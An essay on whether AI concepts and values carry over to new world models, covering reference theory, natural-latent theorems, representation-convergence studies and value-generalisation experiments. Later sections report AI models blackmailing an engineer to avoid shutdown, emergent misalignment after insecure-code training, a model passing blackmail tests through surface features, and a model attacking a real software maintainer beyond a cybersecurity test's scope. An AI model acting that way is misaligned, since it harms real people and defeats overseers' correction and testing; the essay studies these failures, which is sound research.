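Once the diamond maximiser knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether something made of carbon-14 can count as diamond, a question its programmers could not have asked. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds, but it is heavier and radioactive, so a diamond made of it would slowly turn into nitrogen.

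In *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, Hendry (2006) defends the externalist view that nuclear charge, the number of protons in an atom, has determined what the names of elements refer to since the eighteenth century. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier used the names for substances that survive chemical change, form part of other substances and explain how those substances behave. Nuclear charge determines nearly all of an atom's chemical behaviour, while its weight has very little effect. For example, chlorine atoms of the two common weights react at speeds that differ by a factor of only about 1.01. So Lavoisier's use of the names tied them to nuclear charge, although he had never heard of it, and carbon-14 was carbon before anyone discovered it.

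Schloeder argues that history does not support this. In 1913 Frederick Soddy reported that some substances were chemically identical but differed in weight. Chemists could not separate one of them, Radium G, from lead. Soddy wrote that it should be called "lead", while his colleague Alexander Russell believed it was a different element. But Soddy also sometimes wrote of distinct elements that shared one place in the periodic table. Chemists used both ways of speaking for about a decade, until "isotopes of one element" became standard.

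Schloeder concludes that the earlier meaning of "lead" left open whether Radium G was lead. Friedrich Waismann called this feature of language *open texture*. If the earlier meaning had already settled that Radium G was lead, chemists should have tried to discover this, but they seem to have chosen whichever way of speaking was more convenient.

This evidence is weaker than Schloeder suggests. He finds no trace of a debate about what elements really are, but Hendry describes a prolonged one about how to define them. When an international union of chemists proposed in 1923 to define elements by nuclear charge, some objected that this was a property for physicists. In the 1930s Ida Noddack proposed a system of about 260 elements, one for each isotope. On the other hand, we would expect chemists to debate the best definition if they had a decision to make. Scerri (2006), in *On the Continuity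 of Reference of the Elements*, also objects that Hendry's argument about oxygen does not extend to every element.

Joseph LaPorte's example of heavy water makes the externalist answer look less secure. Heavy water contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. LaPorte imagines scientists who leave Earth before anyone knows about isotopes and reach a planet with heavy water in its rivers. Fish from Earth soon die in it, so the travellers decide that it isn't water. The scientists at home learn about isotopes and decide that heavy water is water. LaPorte thinks neither group has made a mistake, but Massimi (2012) disputes this in *Dwatery ocean*. Hendry replies that hydrogen is an extreme case and that chemists' interests still favour classifying elements by nuclear charge.

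But the diamond maximiser's programmers may not share the interests of chemists. Carbon-14 would do if they wanted diamonds for a chemistry laboratory, but not if they wanted stones that last for a million years. Hendry's argument shows at most that "carbon", as chemists use the word, includes carbon-14. The programmers could accept that and still say they didn't want diamonds made of carbon-14.

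### Are chimpanzees persons?

The same difficulty arises for concepts that matter more. Suppose an AI's goals give special protection to persons, and its training examples were all either typical humans or things like chairs. It then learns that minds depend on brains with many parts. Chimpanzees have many of the same brain parts as we do, but their frontal cortex is smaller, and they seem to lack language in which sentences can contain other sentences. Even if the AI knows all the relevant facts about chimpanzees' brains and abilities, it still has to decide whether "person" includes them.

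For a descriptivist, whether chimpanzees are persons depends on how much each part of the description of a person counts. Chimpanzees fit well if persons are above all beings who can suffer and care for one another, but badly if persons are above all beings who can make promises and give reasons. Jackson and Pettit would leave the weighting to mature folk morality, which people would reach only after thinking through questions like this one.

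An externalist would ask what else is of the same kind as the human samples. The samples were all human beings, but they were also all primates and all creatures with feelings, so the qua problem arises again. Sayre-McCord's appeal to the best moral theory doesn't help, because the AI would need to know whether chimpanzees matter before it could find out whether "person" includes them.

Neither theory gives an AI any reason to protect chairs as persons, or to stop protecting human beings once it learns that they consist of cells. But the theories leave other answers open, so anyone who rewrites "person" in terms of brain regions is deciding how much chimpanzees matter, even if they don't realise it. Pain raises a similar question. Pärnpuu points out that different physical states can realise pain in humans and chimpanzees, so a translation that tied "pain" to the details of human brains would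 leave out chimpanzees' pain.

An AI could leave some of these questions open by classifying unclear cases as ambiguous and preferring plans that avoid them. A diamond maximiser could make its diamonds from ordinary carbon instead of carbon-14, and would lose little by doing so. This caution is less useful with chimpanzees, because they already exist. An AI that manages a forest or plans medical experiments will affect them whatever it does. Even a policy of treating them as persons until someone decides otherwise gives their interests a particular weight against those of the people who need the timber or the medicine.

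## Which concepts would any good model of the world share, and are values among them?

Working out what "person" should become in a new ontology would be easier if every good model of the world had to share some concepts. Accurate prediction alone does not ensure this, because two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions and still describe the underlying reality in completely different terms, a point W. V. Quine popularised.

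This indeterminacy is easy to produce in a neural network. Suppose the last step of a network adds two internal numbers, 2 and 3, and outputs 5. If we double the first number and have the last step halve it before adding, the output is still 5. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case. If a network computes its output as *Wh*, where *h* is a list of internal numbers and *W* is a matrix, we can replace *h* with *Vh* and *W* with *WV*⁻¹ for any invertible matrix *V*. The output stays the same, because *WV*⁻¹*Vh* = *Wh*. No amount of data about the network's task can determine which version the network uses.

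### When a concept has to carry over

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that some concepts carry over from one model to another despite this freedom. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observable parts of an environment, *X*₁ and *X*₂. The two models assign the same probabilities to all possible observations of these parts. Each model explains the observations with a latent variable, Λ, and the two latents may be entirely different. Alice wants to know whether her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out the value of hers.

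The answer depends on two conditions. A latent **mediates** between *X*₁ and *X*₂ if it accounts for everything they have in common. Once we know its value, learning about *X*₁ gives us no further information about *X*₂:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ)

A latent is **redundant** if either part on its own is enough to determine it:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

A *natural latent* meets both conditions. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a less formal introduction, has an example. Alice draws a picture with random green and purple lines and sends Bob only the green ones. Bob adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent between the two pictures because they include everything the pictures share and nothing else.

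Wentworth and Lorell's main example is the temperature of a gas that has settled down in a closed container. Take two small regions of the gas, well apart from each other. Either region is enough for a very precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is redundant, at least approximately. Once we know it, the exact movements of the molecules on the left tell us practically nothing about those on the right, so it also mediates. Other facts about the gas meet only one of the conditions:

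| Candidate | Accounts for all that the two regions share? | Can we work it out from either region alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature | yes | yes |
| The state of every molecule in the left region | yes | no |
| Whether the temperature is above 20 degrees | no | yes |

The first theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redundant latent, and suppose we know the value of Λ. *X*₁ and *X*₂ are then independent, so anything we calculate from *X*₁ is independent of anything we calculate from *X*₂. But we can calculate Λ′ from either, and the two answers always agree. If Λ′ were 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, two independent calculations would disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Since they never disagree, *p* must be 0 or 1, so Λ determines Λ′.

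By the second theorem, when both agents' latents mediate, Alice can be certain that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" follows from the first theorem, since Bob's latent is a mediator and hers is redundant. For the "only if", Bob could use *X*₁ as his latent, as in the second row of the table. It mediates trivially, because once we know *X*₁ there is nothing left to learn about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also have used *X*₂, so hers must be a function of *X*₂ as well, which makes it redundant. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other.

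This result is stronger than the one from de Blanc's corridor, because Alice doesn't need a list of Bob's states or any knowledge of what his model looks like. A scientist could use it to check whether a concept is likely to carry over to a theory that nobody has thought of yet. But it guarantees only that Bob's latent *contains* the information. If his latent is the state of every molecule on the left, he has no separate variable for temperature, and we would have to calculate it. Similarly, an AI might model patients using only nerve cells and hormones. Its model could contain enough information to determine who was in pain without any single part representing pain, and finding the right calculation might be hard.

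Wentworth and Lorell suggest that minds will often use natural latents anyway. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it suits a system that can pass on only a limited amount of information. It is also the largest redundant latent, so it suits a system that can't rely on any single observation. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if the babies hadn't already worked out most of the things a word might plausibly refer to. This partly answers the quus problem by explaining why people seldom consider candidates like quus. It also makes more precise how some properties might be easier to refer to than others, as reference magnetism requires.

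### Carol's coin

Real concepts rarely meet either condition exactly, so it matters that the theorems tolerate small errors. The unit of error is the bit, the amount of uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. *H*(Λ′ | Λ) is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains, on average, once we know Λ. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂, then

*H*(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin whose bias, for all she knows, could be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (whether heads or tails came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches and ε₁ is 0. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second nearly always has the same median unless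 the coin is almost fair.

The remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, which a rough calculation explains. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt about the first median only when the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then close to one bit. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits, or 0.058 bits if we track the two redundancy errors separately.

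Whether such a guarantee holds can depend on how we divide up the observations. A single flip provides very little information about the bias, so the bias is nowhere near redundant across 2,000 separate flips, but it is redundant if we group them into two large batches. Similarly, one of the lonely man's messages provides hardly any evidence about whether the chatbot is isolating him, while the first four months and the last four might each show it clearly.

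### What the theorems take for granted

Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide the world into *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each must have a latent that accounts for everything the two parts share. A natural latent may also not exist. For instance, the heights of mothers and daughters are related, but no informative quantity can be worked out exactly from either height alone.

The agents must also make the same predictions, and a close match is not always enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a cable that carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, and gives a probability of about one in a quadrillion (2⁻⁵⁰) that it is unrelated noise. Bob is almost sure that it is noise, and gives the same tiny probability that it is a copy. For Alice, the whole message is a natural latent between input and output. For Bob, the two ends share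 nothing, so his natural latent is empty. Their concepts differ by a million bits, although about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to turn either agent's view into the other's.

A reader of the post replied that a little evidence sometimes *should* change our concepts drastically, as a decisive experiment can in science. Another doubted that people and language models would differ the way Alice and Bob do, since their experience overlaps so much. Both replies seem fair, but a very capable AI would presumably predict many things much better than we do, and the theorems guarantee nothing about those things. The theorems can still apply to any two parts of the world that the AI and its developers predict equally well.

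Agents that share a concept can still care about different things. Alice and Bob can both have the concept of temperature while she wants the room warm and he wants it cold. A torturer needs the concept of suffering as much as a nurse does. If human values were natural latents, an AI's model would contain them and we could hope to find them there, but the AI might use them only to predict what people do.

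### Suffering, harm and fairness

Nobody has shown that any value concept is a natural latent, so the cases that follow only illustrate how one might check.

Suffering is a promising candidate because it shows in how people move, in their pulse and hormones, and in what they tell us. If half the patients in a hospital ward are in severe pain, and a grimace and a raised pulse are each correct signs of it nine times out of ten, then either sign alone leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a patient is in pain. Even if mediation held exactly, the theorem would guarantee only that another model leaves no more than 0.94 bits, which is barely less than the original 1 bit. If we replace the single signs with a week's record of each, and each record is right 99 times out of 100, the bound falls to 0.16 bits. So suffering could be close to redundant across long records even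 if it is far from redundant across single observations.

Mediation is harder to satisfy. During surgery, an unconscious patient's pulse may rise and muscles may twitch in response to the knife, although the patient feels nothing. Movement and pulse therefore share something besides suffering, the body's reaction to injury, and a model of just these two observables might have a latent for that reaction and none for suffering. Patients' reports afterwards that they felt nothing would help to separate the two. But infants and animals can't give such reports, and we often want an AI to recognise their suffering too.

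For harm, the choice of observables may determine which concept comes out as natural. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the labels that two members of the company's staff gave to the same advice, they share the staff's common blind spots, such as trust in confident medical language. The natural latent, if there is one, would then be close to the staff's shared opinion. If *X*₁ is the staff's labels and *X*₂ is hospital records and interviews with families, the two no longer share that opinion, and what they do share is likely to be closer to harm. The discussion of selection suggested the same remedy for a different reason.

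The conditions can also count against harmful*, which ignores damage built up over months. Suppose we learn that no single message injured the lonely man. His sister's account of the past year and his doctor's notes would still have a lot in common, because both reflect his isolation. Harmful* does not account for this overlap, so it fails to mediate between them.

Fairness may depend on who is judging. In the workshop, Ana might think a fair division follows hours worked, while Cleo, who has two children, thinks it should also follow need. An AI could infer Ana's standard from either her protests or her votes, so it could have a natural latent for what Ana considers fair, and another for Cleo. One woman's behaviour reveals the other's standard only where they agree, for example that it would be unfair to give Ben nothing. An AI could therefore predict every argument in the workshop without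 having a variable for fairness itself.

A moral realist such as Sayre-McCord could answer that Ana and Cleo are both responding to fairness and that at least one of them is making mistakes. Fairness would then resemble Carol's bias, which becomes clear only over many flips. This is possible, but the comparison requires the mistakes to be roughly independent. If people tend to favour whatever standard benefits them, asking more people will mostly show who benefits from what. An expressivist would not expect to find such a latent, because on that view calling a division unfair doesn't report a fact that several observations could share.

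### Do separately trained networks represent things alike?

Wentworth and Lorell cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that concepts converge in practice. Its hypothesis is that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In the paper's analogy to Plato's cave, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks recover more of what casts them as they improve.

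Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks were more alike than those that did badly. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia photographs and their captions. For each photograph, they listed the ten other photographs that the vision model placed closest to it. For its caption, they listed the ten other captions that the language model placed closest. The score is the average share of photographs in the first list whose captions appear in the second. Better language models had higher scores.

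They offer three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove a result about an idealised world in which every event has exactly one photograph and exactly one caption. A network that learns which observations tend to occur together will, under certain conditions, end up measuring the similarity of two observations *a* and *b* as

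log [P(*a* | *b*) / P(*a*)]

plus a constant, where P(*a* | *b*) is the probability of *a* occurring near *b*. Since captions and photographs match one to one, these probabilities are the same for both, and so are the similarities. Colours give some support to this outside the ideal case. Networks that learned from text and a model built from which colours appear together in images arranged colours in roughly the same way, which was also close to how people perceive them.

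The highest agreement score between vision and language models was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this shows strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot still to explain. They also conceded that an image can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". This matters for value concepts because rights, consent and fairness are much harder to show in an image than physical things such as dogs.

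Several groups have since tested the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that large networks can look alike by chance. Wider networks get higher chance scores on some measures, and deeper ones give researchers more layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions to break the real matches, recorded the resulting scores, and counted only similarity above that level. The correlation between similarity and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares all the similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for the measure based on neighbours. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

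In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubted that vision and language models agree in detail even about nearest neighbours. Among 1,024 photographs, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car, so it will be the same in both kinds of model. Among millions, the nearest match may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model. When they raised the number of candidates from 1,024 to 15 million, the agreement score between vision and language models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collections grew. Agreement between vision and language was stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, so the two kinds of model do share broad categories.

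Shi and colleagues argue that these studies conflict partly because some of their tests are stricter than others. Two networks can give every item the same neighbours but different distances, so they may pass one test and fail a stricter one. Comparing a fixed list of ten neighbours also becomes a finer test as the collection grows, which explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found. The correction for chance can distort a trend if researchers apply it after picking the best-matching layers. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues therefore think it remains open whether networks converge on the whole pattern of distances.

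*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) defends a version of the hypothesis in which models share relations but not distances. Its evidence for large-scale agreement comes from connecting all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links, then comparing those links between models. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds less evidence of large-scale agreement than it seems to.

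### The world or the training text?

Networks may agree because they learned from the same source. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect agreement on broad categories because the networks' internet data overlaps. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the likeness between trained language models to their shared design as well as the shared statistics of their data. It reports that untrained networks with random connections looked more alike than trained ones. This is a strong reason not to treat a raw similarity score as evidence of a common model of reality. Training may still contribute to the likeness, because the same study found almost none in the models' first layers, where each model splits up text in its own way, and much more in the middle layers. The inputs researchers choose for a comparison also matter, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*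 (2026) points out, and there is no consensus about what the networks are converging on.

The comparison between vision and language models is better evidence than one between two language models, because photographs and captions are different kinds of data. The models also share roughly what we would expect from the theorems. A photograph and its caption both show that there is a car, so a variable for cars is redundant across them. The models differ on details such as the car's pose, which the caption rarely mentions, and its make, which the photograph may not show. But people chose what to photograph and what to write in the captions, so the models might share a category because it interests people, and not because any good model would need it. Networks trained on instrument data, without human choices about what to record, would provide a better test.

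Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues from this kind of likeness that language models have at least "weak" reference, meaning that their words are about some representation of the world, though not necessarily the world itself. Researchers can match the words of two languages without any translations, by comparing the patterns that networks learned from each. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the networks had learned only how words follow one another or relate to other words. The matching shows that the patterns carry a lot of information about what people talk about, but whether that amounts to reference depends on what else a theory of reference requires.

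Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity between networks can't settle what their states represent. Two frogs have very similar brains, but comparing them won't tell us whether their states are about flies or about small, dark, moving things. Similarly, two language models could have matching states for "harmful" because both track harm, or because both track what people who write about harm believe. Landau and Keren recommend studying what a network uses a state for, including which other parts of the network respond to it and how it contributes to success or failure at a task.

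It would be disappointing if networks agreed on a concept like temperature only because they were trained on the same text. It would be less disappointing for fairness, because on an externalist view human text may give the word "fair" its reference in every model. But the models would also all inherit the same mistakes from that text, so their agreement would not be evidence that the text was right.

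## What do experiments on trained models show about how values carry over?

Two networks can share a concept and still use it differently, so we can't predict how either will behave outside its training by comparing their internal states. Researchers can test this behavior directly by training a model on one kind of case and observing it in another. An early test used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies to reach a coin.

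*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and then moved the coin. The agents still competently went to the right end and generally ignored the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and its agent got the coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that only heads right will run into many coins by accident, and the trained agent may have done slightly better than the baseline just because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall forever while the coin lay behind it.

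More varied training largely fixed the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Those levels ruled out "go to the right end", but they still fitted "get the coin if it is in the rightmost fifth, and otherwise go to the right end". The agent didn't learn this quus-like rule. The new levels worked because they excluded the only simple alternative to the intended goal.

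The first agents may have had a concept of the right end and none of the coin, or they may have registered the coin but had no tendency to go to it. Theories of reference also conflict over this case, as they did over the frog, and the agents' behavior doesn't show which theory is right. If a state's content depends on what triggers it, the state that sent the agents right was about the end of the level. If content depends on what made the response earn reward, the state was about the coin, because the agents were rewarded for getting the coin and not for touching the wall.

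### Training on one value and testing on others

Training a language model on one value may affect the other values it learns. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured these effects for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For each value, they trained a separate copy of each of four open base models, two from the Olmo family and two from the Qwen family.

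The experiments used two training methods. In one, the model saw 4,000 pairs of responses and learned to favour the one in each pair that better fitted the value. In the other, it learned to imitate responses that fitted the value, using about 5,000 prompts. Existing collections of paired responses had enough examples for only 49 of the 66 values, so the comparison covers training on those 49 and testing on all 66.

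The tests were 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. A language model scored how well each choice fitted the value in question. Let *a* be the base model's average score for some value, between 0 and 1, and let *a*′ be its score after training on a different value. The generalisation score is

*G* = (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*), if *a*′ is at least *a*

*G* = (*a*′ − *a*) / *a*, if *a*′ is less than *a*

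Suppose a base model acts honestly in 60% of the scenarios that involve honesty. If training it on kindness raises this to 80%, the training has closed half of the gap to 100%, so *G* = 0.5. If the training lowers it to 45%, the model acts honestly a quarter less often than before, so *G* = −0.25. A score of −1 would mean that it never acts honestly in these scenarios.

Liu and colleagues then asked what could have predicted these scores before training. For each pair of values, they calculated how similar the two values were by some measure, and checked whether more similar pairs had higher generalisation scores. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the measure ranked the pairs in exactly the same order as their scores, and 0 would mean that it didn't help predict the order.

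One measure compared written descriptions of the values, which a separate model had turned into lists of numbers. Its correlation with the generalisation scores was only 0.05. Other measures used examples of responses that upheld or violated each value. One of these, a *persona vector*, is a network's average internal activity when it processes responses that uphold a value, minus its average activity when it processes responses that violate it. The best measures based on internal activity reached a correlation of 0.45. No measure of similarity could have reached 1, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on kindness may affect honesty more than training on honesty affects kindness. Liu and colleagues estimate that the highest possible correlation for a similarity measure was 0.89.

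The poor result for descriptions is no evidence against descriptivism, because those descriptions were sentences about the values, and a different model processed them. Descriptivists care about the pattern of connections inside the trained network, which need not resemble any sentence. Two values could have very different dictionary entries but closely related roles in how a model decides. Measures of internal activity come somewhat closer to these roles, since they record what happens when the network applies a value. But a descriptivist would also need to know what causes the activity and what it leads to, and an average difference in activity shows neither.

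Training a model on one value regularly changes how it treats others, which is evidence against the idea that it learns each value as an isolated rule. The results don't show what changed, however. If a model trained on kindness acts more honestly, it may have become better at noticing dishonesty, or it may now give dishonesty more weight when it chooses. It may also have picked up a cautious style that the scoring model scores as honesty. A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the experiment covered models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026.

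### A shared space of values

Liu and colleagues also used persona vectors to compare how different models arrange the 66 values. For each of the eight combinations of model and training method, they calculated the similarity between every pair of values. The correlations between these patterns of similarity averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.93. If one model represents two values as close together and a third as far away, the other models usually do too. Liu and colleagues describe this as initial evidence that models share a space of values.

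The figure of 0.84 measures only how similarly the values are arranged. Like other similarities between networks, it doesn't establish what the values are about, and it might come from the human text that all these models learned from. The correlations also depended on the set-up. The smaller Olmo and Qwen models had a correlation of 0.90 when both were in the paired-response set-up, but the smaller Olmo model had a correlation of only 0.82 with itself across the two set-ups.

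Still, the arrangement has practical consequences. Liu and colleagues trained copies of one Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted into each conversation a message that went against the model's values, as though the model had sent it, and checked whether the model returned to those values. Models tended to resist better when their six values were close together in the shared space (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the written descriptions of the values was a much weaker predictor (0.12).

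They also used the method to sort 266 values from real conversations into four groups: users' relationships and emotional growth; society's long-term welfare and people outside the conversation; rigorous work; and professional norms and intellectual honesty. This grouping matched the effects of training better than two earlier classifications did. If it is right, a company that trained its chatbot only to avoid harming society might do little for the lonely man, because his case seems to belong with relationships and emotional growth.

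### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. When they asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model trained on these examples didn't become misaligned, even though the code was just as flawed.

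Other training has had similar effects. Liu and colleagues cite work in which models that learned to flatter users, or to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored, went on to misbehave in other ways. Even when researchers trained models to be warmer and more empathetic, the models made substantially more errors and became more likely to promote conspiracy theories. But training on specific positive traits has sometimes improved behaviour across many tests.

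The control experiment is good evidence that Betley and colleagues' model learned more than a surface feature of the code. Both sets of examples contained the same kind of code, but in one the assistant was betraying the user and in the other it was doing what the user wanted. The model must have been sensitive to something like that difference, and what it learned carried over to conversations without code.

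Researchers at OpenAI proposed an explanation later in 2025, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found a signal inside the network that was active for morally questionable characters in ordinary text and became more active after this kind of training. Strengthening the signal made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. On this explanation, the model had already learned how such characters act, and the training made it more likely to act like one.

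This looks more like a change of motive than a change of concept. A model that is reliably harmful in many situations presumably needs some idea of what harms people, as a torturer does. But that idea might be only a stereotype of how fictional villains behave. One useful test would be whether the model also isolates the lonely man. A model following the stereotype would tell him to take a dangerous dose, while one that aimed at harm itself might be kind to him and discourage him from calling his sister.

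### Teaching reasons

Alignment training is meant to produce broad effects in the other direction. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure that had appeared in models across the industry. In fictional scenarios, some models with a strong goal pursue it unethically when given the opportunity, for example by blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut them down. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, several kinds of extra training and measured how often it behaved unethically, averaged across three scenarios. They give the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

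| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| An AI turns down similar opportunities | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI turns down similar opportunities and discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| A person faces a dilemma and asks an AI for advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The first kind of training had surprisingly little effect, although it included about 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing in situations much like the tests. To get responses that discussed values, the researchers added instructions about ethics when they generated the examples, then removed the instructions before training. The advice examples were very different from the tests, because the AI in them had no opportunity to misbehave. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text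 about situations like the tests, and the model also did better in a separate, broader assessment.

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the tests. Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. We would expect this if Sonnet 4.5 had partly learned a surface feature, such as the typical plot of these scenarios. The training also made the test less useful, since the model could pass without having improved much in general.

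The success of the advice fits Jackson and Pettit's view that learning moral words involves learning to reason with them. But Kutasov and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A model had rewritten the advice to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no training. The rewriting may have improved much about the advice besides its reasons.

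There is also evidence that motive was the original problem. One model that chose blackmail described its plan as an "ethical gray area" that "could be considered blackmail", but went ahead because it judged its goal to be more important. It had identified the act well enough but gave that judgement too little weight. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The different name is unlikely to have changed what the model meant by "sabotage", but it could easily have changed whose values the model acted on.

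Kutasov and colleagues think the model continued these scenarios as if they were the opening of a dramatic story, producing the behavior it had learned to associate with AIs in such stories. It probably learned many of those associations from science fiction. So they also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on new stories about AIs that behave admirably. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, yet this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

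In a group of models that had learned from such documents, the ones that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less often, which suggests that the models had done more than memorise it. But they answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, and Opus 4.5 still showed this gap. A model can evidently know which values Claude is supposed to have without fully adopting them.

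These results all come from one company's tests of its own models, most of them small or medium-sized, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic interpretability team that studies what happens inside the company's models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that most of the obvious methods worked badly and that good results depended on the details of the data.

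*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents devised training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in long conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing benchmarks already measure. There may be no benchmark for a problem like a chatbot gradually replacing someone's friends, and without one nobody would know whether a method had worked on it.

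### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

The UK AI Security Institute's replay of its July 2026 cybersecurity test separates a model's judgement of harm from its behaviour more sharply than any of these experiments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer because it believed the maintainer was part of a simulation.

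Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the model works from summaries of what it has done. The researchers took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to it, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator standing in for the outside world, or asked it about the attack.

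With about four additions, Mythos 5 stated more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. They were rightly alarmed that it attacked at all after such an instruction. But the instruction did prevent most attacks, after information about real people had prevented none.

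Sayre-McCord's test for whether someone is talking about the right thing was to see if learning relevant facts would change their verdict. Mythos 5 passes a version of this test, because its verdict on the attack changed when it learned that the maintainer was real. However, its behavior didn't change, which is consistent with the model having a usable concept of harm that doesn't guide what it does.

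The gap also appeared in models other than Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in situations where they stated, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

It is less certain that the models judged the attack harmful *while* they were attacking. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the models may have had the concept of harm but, focused on the task, never applied it to what they were doing.

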